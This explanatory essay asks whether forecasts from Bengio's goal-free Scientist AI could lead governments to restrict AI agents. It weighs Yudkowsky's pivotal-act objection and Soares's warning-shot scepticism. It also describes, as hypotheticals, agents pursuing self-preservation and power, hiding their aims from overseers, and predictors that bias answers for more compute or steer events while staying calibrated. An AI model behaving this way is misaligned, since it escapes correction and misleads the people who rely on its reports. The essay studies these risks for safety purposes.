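# Could trustworthy AI forecasts persuade governments to restrict AI agents?

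## The objection that one safe system does not stop other builders, and the forecasting reply

Critics of proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) object that one safe system does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Supporters of the forecasting reply answer that an AI system with a proven record of accurate predictions could forecast the danger from other AI systems so convincingly that governments would restrict those systems by law.

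The objection matters a good deal for Scientist AI, a question-answering system that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed and that his Montréal nonprofit, LawZero, is developing. Scientist AI would answer with probabilities and have no goals of its own, whereas the leading AI companies are mostly trying to build agents. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the project.

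### Agents and predictors

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions in the world. A modest example is a coding assistant that reads a program, edits it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. A non-agentic predictor only returns a probability when someone asks it a question.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the predictor takes a question X, with its context, and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. For example, X might be "a company gives this model unrestricted internet access" and Y might be "within a year the model has copied itself to computers the company does not control". The predictor might return 4%, and it keeps no memory of the exchange.

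Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and still have none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one state of the world over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favors winning over losing. A program trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, though it acquires one of sorts if its engineers artificially give one category twice the weight of another. Their central safety claim is that an AI needs all three ingredients to pose the dangers they worry about. Scientist AI has intelligence but no goals, and almost no affordances beyond reporting a probability.

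Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026 for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, compared the idea to a weather model, which has no stake in whether it rains. In *Introducing LawZero* (2025), Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The psychologist comparison is more useful here because the forecasting reply depends on a machine that can model dangerous agents in detail without becoming one.

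However, a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Anyone with access to a good predictor can write a short program that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve some goal, carries out that action and feeds the result back in. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose guardrails against it, along with laws and treaties, since they think technical measures alone will not be enough. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the formal safety case LawZero published in July 2026 addresses the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse of the predictor, or larger agents that someone builds on top of it.

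### Why some researchers fear agents

A system pursuing any goal will usually do better if it keeps running, knows more and controls more resources. A capable agent may therefore come to pursue self-preservation and power because they help it reach that goal, even if nobody asked for either.

Developers could avoid the problem if they knew how to give an agent exactly the goal they intended, but Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. In goal misspecification, the stated goal has loopholes, much as a law does, and the agent follows its wording but not its intent. In goal misgeneralization, the developers may state the goal perfectly, but the agent learns a different one. It behaves well throughout training and testing, then acts in ways they did not intend after release.

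Either failure is tolerable while people can switch the agent off, but frightening if the agent can stop them. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent weaker than its overseers would have reason to hide its aims, and that an agent much stronger than people would have little reason to keep any bargain with them, since bargains tend to last when each side can hurt the other. They think the result could, at the extreme, be human extinction. They say that opinions on the probability vary, and they cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10%. Bengio told Wiblin that as late as 2019 he believed such systems were so far off that society would enjoy the benefits of AI well before it faced the danger.

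This argument does not apply to a predictor with no goals, because there is nothing that survival or power would help it achieve.

### The objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has made the same complaint about question-answering machines for years. In his dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a character named Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and another named Bob keeps finding ways it might still do harm. Alice restricts the design until the machine can only produce proofs of theorems chosen in advance, and a separate checker marks each proof as valid or not. Bob agrees that this might be safe, then asks, "and how is that going to save the world, exactly?" When Alice suggests that it would speed up mathematics, he answers that this is one contribution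 among many and that the danger from other AIs remains.

The best-known account of what would stop other builders is Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" (2022). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Yudkowsky argues that humanity needs a "pivotal act", a single action, made possible by advanced AI, that durably prevents anyone from building an AI that destroys humanity. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He uses it to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act would take, and does not recommend doing it.

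Applied to a predictor, the objection runs like this:

1. A careful group builds a safe predictor, and it works exactly as intended.
2. Other companies and governments go on building agents.
3. Sooner or later one of those agents is both powerful enough and badly enough aimed to end human control. One failure is enough, because nobody gets to undo it.
4. The predictor therefore helps only if it makes possible something that stops all the other builders, and keeps them stopped.

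Bengio and colleagues themselves provide much of the support for the second step. They describe companies competing fiercely for a prize that one estimate puts at 10 quadrillion dollars, and governments that see AI as a route to military advantage. They also say that some developers think the risk is negligible, and that a few people would be content to see AI replace humanity. A safe alternative on the market would not directly change any of these motives.

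Yudkowsky also thinks that no AI can meet the demand in step four and stay harmless. In his view, an AI that is safe only because it is weak is useless, since it cannot stop the other builders. He includes here an AI that merely improves public debate by supplying good arguments, which is fairly similar to the forecasting reply.

Other researchers share the worry about rival builders but reject the remedy. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch argues that the world could reach the same result through a process spread over many institutions, without any one of them carrying out a pivotal act. He thinks this would create less dangerous relations between laboratories and militaries than one laboratory planning to act alone. He also says it would require solving a great many coordination problems, and he does not predict that humanity will solve them.

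### The forecasting reply

People who give the forecasting reply accept that something has to stop every builder, but not that the builder of the safe system has to do it. States already have legislatures, inspectors, export controls and police. On this view, states lack a reason they trust enough to act on for using these powers against AI agents, and a predictor with a long public record of being right could supply one. No developer would then have to disable its rivals' hardware or become so dominant that rivals gave up.

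The forecasting reply depends on why governments have not restricted AI agents. If the main reason is doubt about whether agents are dangerous, a trusted forecast would remove that doubt. The forecast would make little difference if the main obstacle is money, rivalry or slow institutions.

People make this reply in various forms in debate, but no laboratory has adopted it as its official plan. The closest argument in a well-known text is in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He calls the idea of a pivotal act "misguided" and lists several ways well-behaved AI systems could lower the risk without one, including "convincingly demonstrating the risk posed by unaligned AI". But he was writing about aligned AI systems in general, and such a demonstration could just as well be an experiment as a forecast. He prefers ordinary policy influence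 to seizing overwhelming power, but concedes that "don't build powerful AI systems" is a hard policy to secure, because it requires a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed even when the temptations were smaller.

Yudkowsky's Alice also comes briefly near the idea when she proposes asking the machine which of two policies would better get the world out of its trouble with AI. Bob replies that nobody could trust what it said, since a machine with hidden goals would choose its answer to serve those goals. LawZero designed Scientist AI to remove that doubt.

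LawZero's stated plans focus on research and technical safety rather than on persuading governments. Bengio and colleagues foresee three main uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, checking agents' proposed actions and blocking harmful ones, and helping researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence. On its website, LawZero describes its work as technical solutions to AI misalignment. The aim closest to the forecasting reply appears in a World Economic Forum profile, which includes advancing "the understanding of AI risks and how to avoid them", but this is far from a plan to persuade governments.

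Bengio told Wiblin that after the guardrail he wants to turn the predictor into an agent with the same safety guarantees, because the world is demanding agents. He also wants a treaty under which countries develop advanced AI safely, do not use it to dominate one another, and share the benefits. He and his colleagues hope that a safe substitute will make global regulation easier by leaving countries with less to give up. This mechanism differs from persuading governments with forecasts, and either could work without the other.

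They also concede much of the objection. They write that regulations and treaties can reduce the danger from rogue systems but not remove it, and that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary as a defense.

### Five links

For the forecasting reply to succeed, five things have to go right in order.

| Link | What has to happen | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The predictor is right about the risk from agents | "The case that forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot earn such authority" |
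| Belief | Decision-makers believe the forecast | The same section, and "Experiments on how officials use evidence" |
| Action | They restrict agents because of it | "What happened when governments were warned about climate change"; "Other warnings that governments heeded or ignored"; "How governments have responded to AI warnings so far" |
| Rivals | Competing states restrict agents too | "Whether rival states would restrict agents together" |
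| Timing | The restrictions arrive before a catastrophic agent does, and hold | The sections on climate change, rival states and responses so far |

"The case that trustworthy forecasts could move governments" argues for the whole chain, and "The case that warnings do not stop builders" argues against its last three links.

A government choosing a policy needs conditional forecasts of the probability of catastrophe if agents stay legal and the probability if states restrict them. An overall probability, even if accurate, blends the two and may be low simply because the predictor assigns a high probability to governments restricting agents.

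Belief and action are separate links because a minister can accept that a risk is 10% and still do nothing. The rivals link is there because a ban in one country leaves builders elsewhere free to continue, and may send them new customers. The timing link covers both a law that arrives too late and one that arrives in time but then lapses or goes unenforced while the means of building agents get cheaper.

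Suppose that each link has an 80% chance of holding, which most people would call good odds. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. The 80% figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier links held. (Scientist AI would use the same rule to find the probability of a chain of arguments.) The 80% for rivals, for instance, is the chance that competing states restrict agents given that the forecast was accurate, decision-makers believed it, and the first governments have already acted. The chance that those states restrict agents in general is presumably lower. Using that lower figure would count the possible failure of the earlier links twice, making the reply look weaker than it is.

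Even with the right figures, the chain is demanding, because each of its five links would need to hold with a probability of about 87% to give the whole chain an even chance of success.

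## The case that trustworthy forecasts could move governments

Governments have heard many warnings about AI agents, most of them from people with something to gain or lose. Executives who warn about AI also sell it, and safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously. A minister who would rather not act can always dismiss these warnings as self-interested. Supporters of AI forecasting think that a forecaster with no stake in the matter would remove this excuse.

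They can also argue that governments that trusted such forecasts would fairly naturally act on them. If a government believed that the risk of catastrophe was 30% if agents stayed legal and 2% if states restricted them, self-interest would be reason enough to act, since its own members would be among the victims. Rival governments would face the same danger and could put the same questions to the same system. A forecast can also come before any serious accident, whereas an accident bad enough to convince everyone might be the catastrophe itself. Governments can move quickly once convinced, as many did in early 2020 when they closed much of public life within weeks.

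The machine in this argument comes from Bengio, but the political claim does not.

### How Scientist AI would produce a forecast

The design that Bengio and colleagues published in 2025 combines a world model, which generates theories that would explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight proportional to the probability it assigns to the data multiplied by a score for its simplicity. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its simplicity score, so a theory 10 bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. Statisticians call the resulting set of weights a Bayesian posterior.

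The system answers a question by taking a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Bengio and colleagues consider this safer than ordinary training, which often settles on one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. If one of the other explanations implied that an action was deadly, the answer from a system trained the ordinary way would not reflect that risk.

Here is how the average might work for AI agents, with invented numbers:

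| Theory | Weight | Risk if states do nothing | Risk if states restrict agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agents seek power whatever their goals | 50% | 55% | 3.4% |
| Agents seek power only if developers set their goals carelessly | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| Agents stay as controllable as other software | 20% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 30% | 2% |

No computer could list every theory, so a neural network would approximate the average.

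The data pose a different problem, because much of what people have written about AI risk is opinion, and a system that imitated it would repeat whatever people usually say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal safety case for the design, therefore proposes giving every record one of two labels. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts, and almost everything else counts as a "communication act", a record of who said what, and on what date.

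If the head of an AI company says that its agents are safe, the dataset records that the executive said so, without treating the claim as true. Training then makes the system treat "the agents are safe" as one possible explanation for the statement, alongside others such as an approaching share sale. A safety researcher's warning is handled the same way. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the model would not conclude that the Earth is flat even if many people said so, because a shared false belief better explains their statements, given everything else we know about the planet.

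This approach suits AI catastrophe, where there is far more opinion than direct observation, but it is also least certain to work there. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues assume that "X is true" will keep its intended meaning in fields with few direct observations, and they leave this premise for experimenters to check. They give requirements for the labeling step but no finished algorithm.

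### Training that never rewards consequences

Whether Scientist AI has a stake in events depends on how engineers train it. Companies train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people like, which encourages flattery. Rewarding a predictor for being right after its release has a similar flaw, because the predictor could raise its score by making the world easier to predict. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) gave the example of a predictor that biases its answers so that engineers will give it more computing power.

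The safety case therefore requires a fixed dataset. Nothing that happens after the system publishes an answer may feed back into the same training run, and developers may not choose between versions by comparing their accuracy after release. They may add later events to the dataset for a future system, as ordinary observations. The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, but training never rewards it for causing any of them. Bengio and colleagues call such training "consequence-invariant" and the resulting predictor "disinterested".

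Real training never quite reaches the ideal posterior, so it might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem of the safety case puts a limit on this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. In his talk, Bengio uses the board game Go to explain why R should be tiny. If only one move in 100 is good and a player must find about 100 good moves in a row, random play succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Deceiving people over a long period also takes many coordinated errors. C should be small because there is no particular reason for training that ignores consequences to favor predictors that deceive.

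The theorem's algebra is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute either in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in tests would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

Some of the theorem's stated limits matter especially for forecasts meant for governments. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it does not protect a government from making a terrible decision because of one wrong number. Its standard of comparison is the posterior, which can itself be wrong if the data contain too little about the relevant hazard. It also does not address whether someone has rigged the data or the starting assumptions to get a particular answer, so it will not reassure an official who suspects LawZero of doing this.

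### What a machine could add to human warnings

Even if the predictor has no stake in the outcome, LawZero has a reputation to protect and a large budget to justify. But outsiders could in principle inspect the dataset, the training code and the rules for releasing answers, and nobody can inspect an expert's motives in the same way.

Because the predictor keeps no memory, Bengio and colleagues expect it to give identical answers to identical questions. Two governments that distrust each other could each run an identical copy and compare results, whereas a human adviser can tell each government what it wants to hear.

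Officials could also question the reasoning. Someone who found the 30% figure absurd could ask where it came from and learn that 27.5 of the 30 points come from the theory that capable agents seek power whatever their goals. They could then ask what supports that theory, and question each part of the answer. But Bengio and colleagues expect many of the system's quick estimates to remain hard to interpret fully, like a human scientist's intuitions.

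If the argument depends on one theory, the natural next step is to test it. Bengio and colleagues propose choosing experiments by their expected information gain, which measures how much the result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. For example, researchers could give capable agents harmless goals and an apparently unguarded chance to take over more computers. Suppose the agents would take this chance with probability 91% if the power-seeking theory is right, and 10% if either of the others is. If they take it, the weight on the power-seeking theory rises from 50% to 90%, and the forecast for doing nothing rises from 30% to about 50%. If they decline, the weight falls to 9% and the forecast to about 9.5%.

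I think this is the most persuasive part of the case, because a government could test the forecast instead of taking it on trust. It could agree beforehand how much each result should change its mind, then pay for the experiment. Human scientists can propose decisive experiments too, but a skeptic may suspect them of choosing tests that favor their own side.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

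A political forecast can change what happens because people act on it. Researchers call this performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), they proposed looking for a stable point, where predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow when people act on them. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

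Sometimes no such point exists. For the government facing a risk of 30% or 2%, this happens if states restrict agents whenever the published risk is 10% or more. If the predictor publishes 30%, states act and the true risk falls to 2%. If it publishes 2%, they do nothing and the true risk is 30%. No published figure can be accurate, however good the predictor, because any figure of 10% or more is too high and any lower figure is too low.

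The safety case states the condition that fails here. A published figure q should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate of the probability of y in context x. In words, q must still be the predictor's estimate once it allows for the effects of publishing q. When no figure qualifies, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the surrounding software could publish the one that comes closest.

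In the example, the closest figure is 10%, which is eight points too high but makes states act. If the risk from doing nothing were 12% instead of 30%, the closest figure would be just under 10%. The technical rule for choosing between inaccurate numbers would then lead states to do nothing and face a 12% risk, when acting would have reduced it to 2%.

Real states would probably respond less abruptly. If the chance of restrictions rises smoothly with the published figure, there is always at least one accurate figure. Say that the chance climbs steadily from zero at a published risk of 0% to certainty at 20%. Publishing 12.5% then gives a 62.5% chance of restrictions, and the overall risk is

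0.625 × 2% + 0.375 × 30% = 12.5%.

This forecast is accurate and nearly useless, because a minister cannot tell from it whether restricting agents makes any difference.

More than one forecast can also be accurate. In an example from the safety case, a point moves left or right one step at a time. If the published probability that it will move right is between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true probability, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with a preference about where the point goes could publish 75% whenever the point was to the left of some target and 25% whenever it was to the right. This would steer the point toward the target, and the predictor's record would still be perfectly calibrated.

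*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a more general result: a predictor can meet a demanding standard of calibration and still have the worst possible average error once people respond to its predictions. A good public record is therefore not enough to show that a predictor isn't steering events. Consequence-invariant training addresses this problem directly, because a predictor that treats left and right alike cannot favor a target on one side. Bengio and colleagues note that such a predictor could still push the point toward the exact middle.

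### Asking for two forecasts

Officials can avoid most of this trouble by asking for the two conditional forecasts instead of an overall figure. The answers, 2% with restrictions and 30% without, stay accurate whatever states decide, provided that publishing them affects the risk only through policy. If companies also took more care because the 30% figure frightened them, the forecasts would have to account for companies' response.

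However, only one of the two forecasts can be tested. If states restrict agents and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether the forecast for unrestricted agents should have been 30%, 3% or 90%. A forecaster could give any number for that case without damaging its record, and a high enough number would prevent the test by persuading states to restrict agents.

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would even have a reason to exaggerate. A common scoring rule penalizes the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the honest forecast is 30% without restrictions on agents and 2% with them, the expected penalties are 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.02. The forecaster therefore expects a penalty about ten times smaller if states restrict agents, because the outcome is then easier to predict. The squared-error rule is "proper",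 meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs, but this holds only if the forecast does not influence which question gets scored.

Scientist AI's training would remove this incentive, since it offers no reward for scores after publication. The system could still make ordinary mistakes about what would have happened under the policy a government didn't choose. Evaluators could look for such mistakes by testing it on smaller policies. If a rule were randomly assigned to some agencies and not others, evaluators could check its forecasts both with and without the rule across many cases. There is a separate dispute about whether accuracy in these tests would carry over to an unprecedented catastrophe.

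The wording of the condition also matters. A forecast of what happens "if states restrict agents" could describe either what restrictions would cause or what one should infer on learning that states have imposed them, and the two readings can lead to opposite recommendations.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that agents are dangerous. If they are, the risk of catastrophe is 60% without restrictions and 4% with them. If they are not, there is no risk either way. Restricting agents therefore cuts the risk from 30% to 2%, as before. But suppose also that states respond to warning signs, and impose restrictions 95% of the time if agents are dangerous and 5% of the time if they are not. If we learn that states have imposed restrictions, the chance that agents are dangerous rises to 95%, and the risk is 0.95 × 4% = 3.8%. If we learn that they have not, that chance falls to 5%, and the risk is 0.05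 × 60% = 3%. Someone who mistook these figures for the effects of the policy would conclude that restrictions make catastrophe slightly more likely.

The forecast has to treat restrictions as an intervention, which researchers on causation write as do(restrict). *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the release of a predictive model the same way. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to answer questions of this form about its own published answers, and the do() clause may change its estimates of the future but not of the past. They concede that their formal language does not yet properly include such clauses. The forecasting reply needs to treat laws the same way and to specify precisely which agents, which states and what enforcement the question covers.

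### Forecasts that nobody reads

An older design rewards an AI only for answers that nobody reads. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering AI that answers as though nobody will ever see what it says. Occasionally, at random, the operators hide an answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time the oracle gets no reward, and the operators switch it off before anyone reads the answer. The oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, and *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram to show that the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies disappears.

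Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. A public prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but the network learned only from cases where its prediction was hidden. Its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

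This apparent defect is helpful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-defeating. If states would do nothing without a warning, a counterfactual oracle would give 30%, and nobody would complain if that number proved too high because states had acted on it.

Training such an oracle on catastrophes would be harder, because the operators would have to hide some real warnings and wait to see whether disaster followed. They would also have to promise not to ask another oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Few governments could keep that promise about a threat to their own survival. Bengio and colleagues would instead have the predictor estimate probabilities on the assumption that its answer has no influence.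 They warn that if this assumption contradicts the data, the probability is undefined and the predictor could give any number.

Hidden answers have a more practical use in building a public record. If governments held a tournament and kept the system with the best record on published forecasts, they would favor systems that influence events, much as rewarding accuracy after release would. They could avoid this by sealing each forecast until the outcome is known.

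### Informing and persuading

Bengio and colleagues give elections as an example of influence that a predictor should not have. A forecast of the winner could change the result, so they suggest that a second copy of the system should check each forecast and withhold any whose influence would violate ethical guidelines. The forecasting reply, however, depends on a forecast influencing politics. Treating the two cases differently is defensible, because officials who ask what a policy would do are asking for help with their own decision, while voters learn little from a prediction of the winner about who would govern well. But people have to draw this line and write it into the guidelines.

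The guardrail in the safety case could also skew which forecasts about AI agents the public sees, even if the predictor itself were unbiased. It blocks an answer if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much compared with withholding it. An honest forecast of high risk would encourage restrictions and make the harm less likely, so the guardrail would allow it. An honest forecast of low risk might encourage states to relax and make the harm somewhat more likely, so the guardrail might block it. The public would then see the alarming forecasts but miss some of the reassuring ones, and officials who understood this would be right to discount what they saw.

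Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail responds to consequences, and they require explicit criteria that auditors can check. Their framework treats silence as the cautious option, and they say that situations where silence is itself risky need separate analysis. Warning governments is one of those situations. A simple precaution would be to fix a list of questions in advance and publish every answer.

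A predictor trained to persuade would no longer be disinterested. If engineers reward it whenever officials support restrictions, they are rewarding a consequence of its answers, which consequence-invariant training rules out. Training ten versions and keeping the most persuasive has the same effect. The resulting system might be right, but its stated confidence would be poor evidence, because training would have favored whatever level of confidence persuaded officials.

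Giving the predictor's figures to a separate persuader, whether a press officer or a chatbot, is more tempting than changing the predictor itself. The probabilities would still be honest, but officials would read them in a text written for effect. A minister would probably get quite different impressions from "restrictions cut the risk from 30% to 2%" and "there is a 70% chance that all will be well if we do nothing", though both are fair reports of the same pair of forecasts.

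Presenters can explain a forecast clearly and remain disinterested. To check that they are only explaining it, they can test whether officials can repeat both figures, name the theory that matters most and describe a result that would change the forecast, without measuring which policy the officials prefer. They can also use the same format when the risk is low. Such a briefing may well persuade fewer people than a skilled campaign would, and supporters of the forecasting reply have to accept this if they want officials to treat the forecast differently from other warnings.

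## The case that warnings do not stop builders

Officials may understand a forecast perfectly and still let developers build AI agents. Critics of the forecasting reply expect this because of what governments did after Covid-19, which was a far more vivid warning than any briefing about probabilities.

Nate Soares of MIRI made this argument in "Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much" (2022). A warning shot is an event that shows people a danger while they still have time to respond. In early 2021, Soares had urged colleagues to treat the pandemic as practice for AI. His test was whether the world would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other pathogen in ways that may make it deadlier or more contagious. He reasoned that if the world could not agree to ban it after losing trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, it would not agree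 to restrict AI either.

He considers AI a much harder case. He says little more than the curiosity of half a dozen researchers drives the virus work, which governments often fund, while enormous commercial interests drive AI. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is also less clear. Yet even on dangerous viruses, he thought that people who shared his concerns had tried hard to change policy and had achieved "approximately nothing".

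Soares also considers the hope that better advisers will hold senior posts by the time AI becomes critical. He has some sympathy for this hope but asks why the voices of reason should be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

A later forum comment is more relevant to the forecasting reply because it concerns AI systems that advise people to coordinate. The commenter argues that such advice needs receptive listeners as well as truth, and compares it to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The commenter says the world already has an "oracle IPCC report" and is still doing too little in response.

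These arguments mix several claims: that officials will not believe a forecast, that they will believe it but do little, that they will restrict the wrong things, and that they will act too late. A more trustworthy predictor would mainly help with the first problem, by making officials more likely to believe the forecast.

### Ignorance or incapacity

Officials have good reason to be unsure whom to believe about AI. A MIRI staff member has acknowledged that officials struggle to judge whether Bengio or Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who rejects Bengio's fears, makes more sense. The staff member thinks officials can fairly easily confirm that nobody has worked out how to control advanced AI, but can't as easily confirm that a solution is generations away.

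Some of Soares's opponents think this ignorance explains most of the inaction. They cite what Stefan Schubert calls "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to imagine that society will drift into a disaster without reacting as the danger becomes clear. On this view, people who saw the danger from AI early mistook other people's ignorance for an inability to act. In 2023, one commenter cited the UK's AI Safety Institute as evidence. The British government was already paying for tests of whether AI models deceive their overseers, although no one had yet shown a clear case of the kind of deception safety researchers most feared. The commenter expected governments to act on their beliefs in some way, though not necessarily well.

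Soares has since moved toward this view, at least on whether officials will believe the threat is real. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. In the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, they answer that an increasing number already have. They quote US politicians of both parties, including one who calls AI the biggest technological threat since the atomic bomb, and write that the main obstacle to recognizing the threat is getting people to understand it.

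However, most of the quotations express alarm without committing the speaker to anything, though one politician does refuse to vote for a measure that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Funding tests is also much easier than restricting an industry, so the British institute is better evidence that officials can believe a warning than that they will act on it.

### What governments did about virus research

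US officials received a warning about gain-of-function research well before Covid-19. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, in 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and a co-author used data on laboratory infections to argue that each such study carried a small but real risk of starting a chain of infection, perhaps even a pandemic. Prominent virologists replied that the two had misinterpreted the data and overstated the risk.

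That summer an accident may have exposed dozens of government laboratory workers to anthrax, and vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storage room. News then broke that another government laboratory had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. In October the Obama administration paused new federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and certain coronaviruses.

So a warning did lead to restrictions on the research before the research had caused a pandemic. It is hard to tell how much Lipsitch's estimate contributed, because the accidents happened at almost the same time. The restriction was also temporary. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, lifted it after three years and two months with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

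A committee in the health department then began to review the riskiest proposals. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the committee examined only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. He also writes that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause, although Undark notes that experts disagree about whether the institute's experiments count as gain-of-function research. Much depended on who decided which experiments the rules covered. A law on AI agents would raise the same problem, because someone would have to decide which systems count as agents, and the developers would know the most about those systems.

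For several years after Covid-19, the record fits Soares's description fairly well. A participant in the discussion of his essay pointed out that about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was dropped from President Biden's main spending plan for lack of public pressure and a strong push from the White House. Florida restricted gain-of-function research in 2023. In September 2024, a US Senate committee approved a bill giving an independent board control of federal funding for risky pathogen research, with 14 of its 15 members in favor. A year later, the 2025 version, the Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), had also got no further than committee.

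President Trump then acted without Congress. In May 2025 he signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directing officials to suspend federally funded work they judged dangerous and to write a permanent policy. That permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes if the consequences for society could be serious. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

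"Approximately nothing" therefore no longer describes US policy. But the policy falls far short of what Soares was asking for, which was a global ban or something equally ambitious. Laboratories that take no federal money may continue, and according to the policy's own footnote, stopping all US research of this kind would take a new law. Purely computational design of new pathogens generally remains legal, and the US only encourages other countries to stop.

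### Was Covid-19 a warning about laboratories?

Most of the people who finally restricted the research already believed that it had caused the pandemic. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya and health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had both said so before they helped bring in the restrictions. Many virologists disagree. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist whom Undark interviewed, considers a laboratory leak plausible but not probable, and thinks the evidence favors an animal origin.

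This makes the pandemic a weaker test than Soares suggests. For officials who thought the virus came from an animal market, the pandemic was a warning about markets, so it is not surprising that they left laboratories alone. Supporters of the forecasting reply could add that a trusted predictor might settle disputes like the one over the virus's origin, and that officials who were convinced about the cause did act.

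Soares has a good answer, which is that the origin should not matter so much. Suppose a line of research has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 20 million people. Its expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year, whether or not it caused the last pandemic. These numbers are invented. Officials could have made a similar calculation in 2020 with whatever probability they found credible, but most of them seem to have waited until they had someone to blame.

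That makes it harder for forecasts of AI catastrophe to persuade governments, because they come before there is anyone to blame. The 2014 pause is more encouraging. It followed near misses, which suggests that a forecast might be most persuasive when a run of smaller accidents makes it easy to believe.

Soares's defenders replied to his critics that Covid-19 was the best test anyone was likely to get, so people should learn what they could from it. The critics answered that governments can handle one problem well and another badly, even when the second is easier. One critic still put the chance that governments would act sanely on AI at only about 10%.

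### Restrictions on the wrong things

A government can also take a warning seriously and respond to it badly. In July 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 research awards under the president's order. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. A letter from an NIH official marked another 172 awards for possible suspension. Yet Britschgi found that the list included almost no work on viruses, which had been the original worry.

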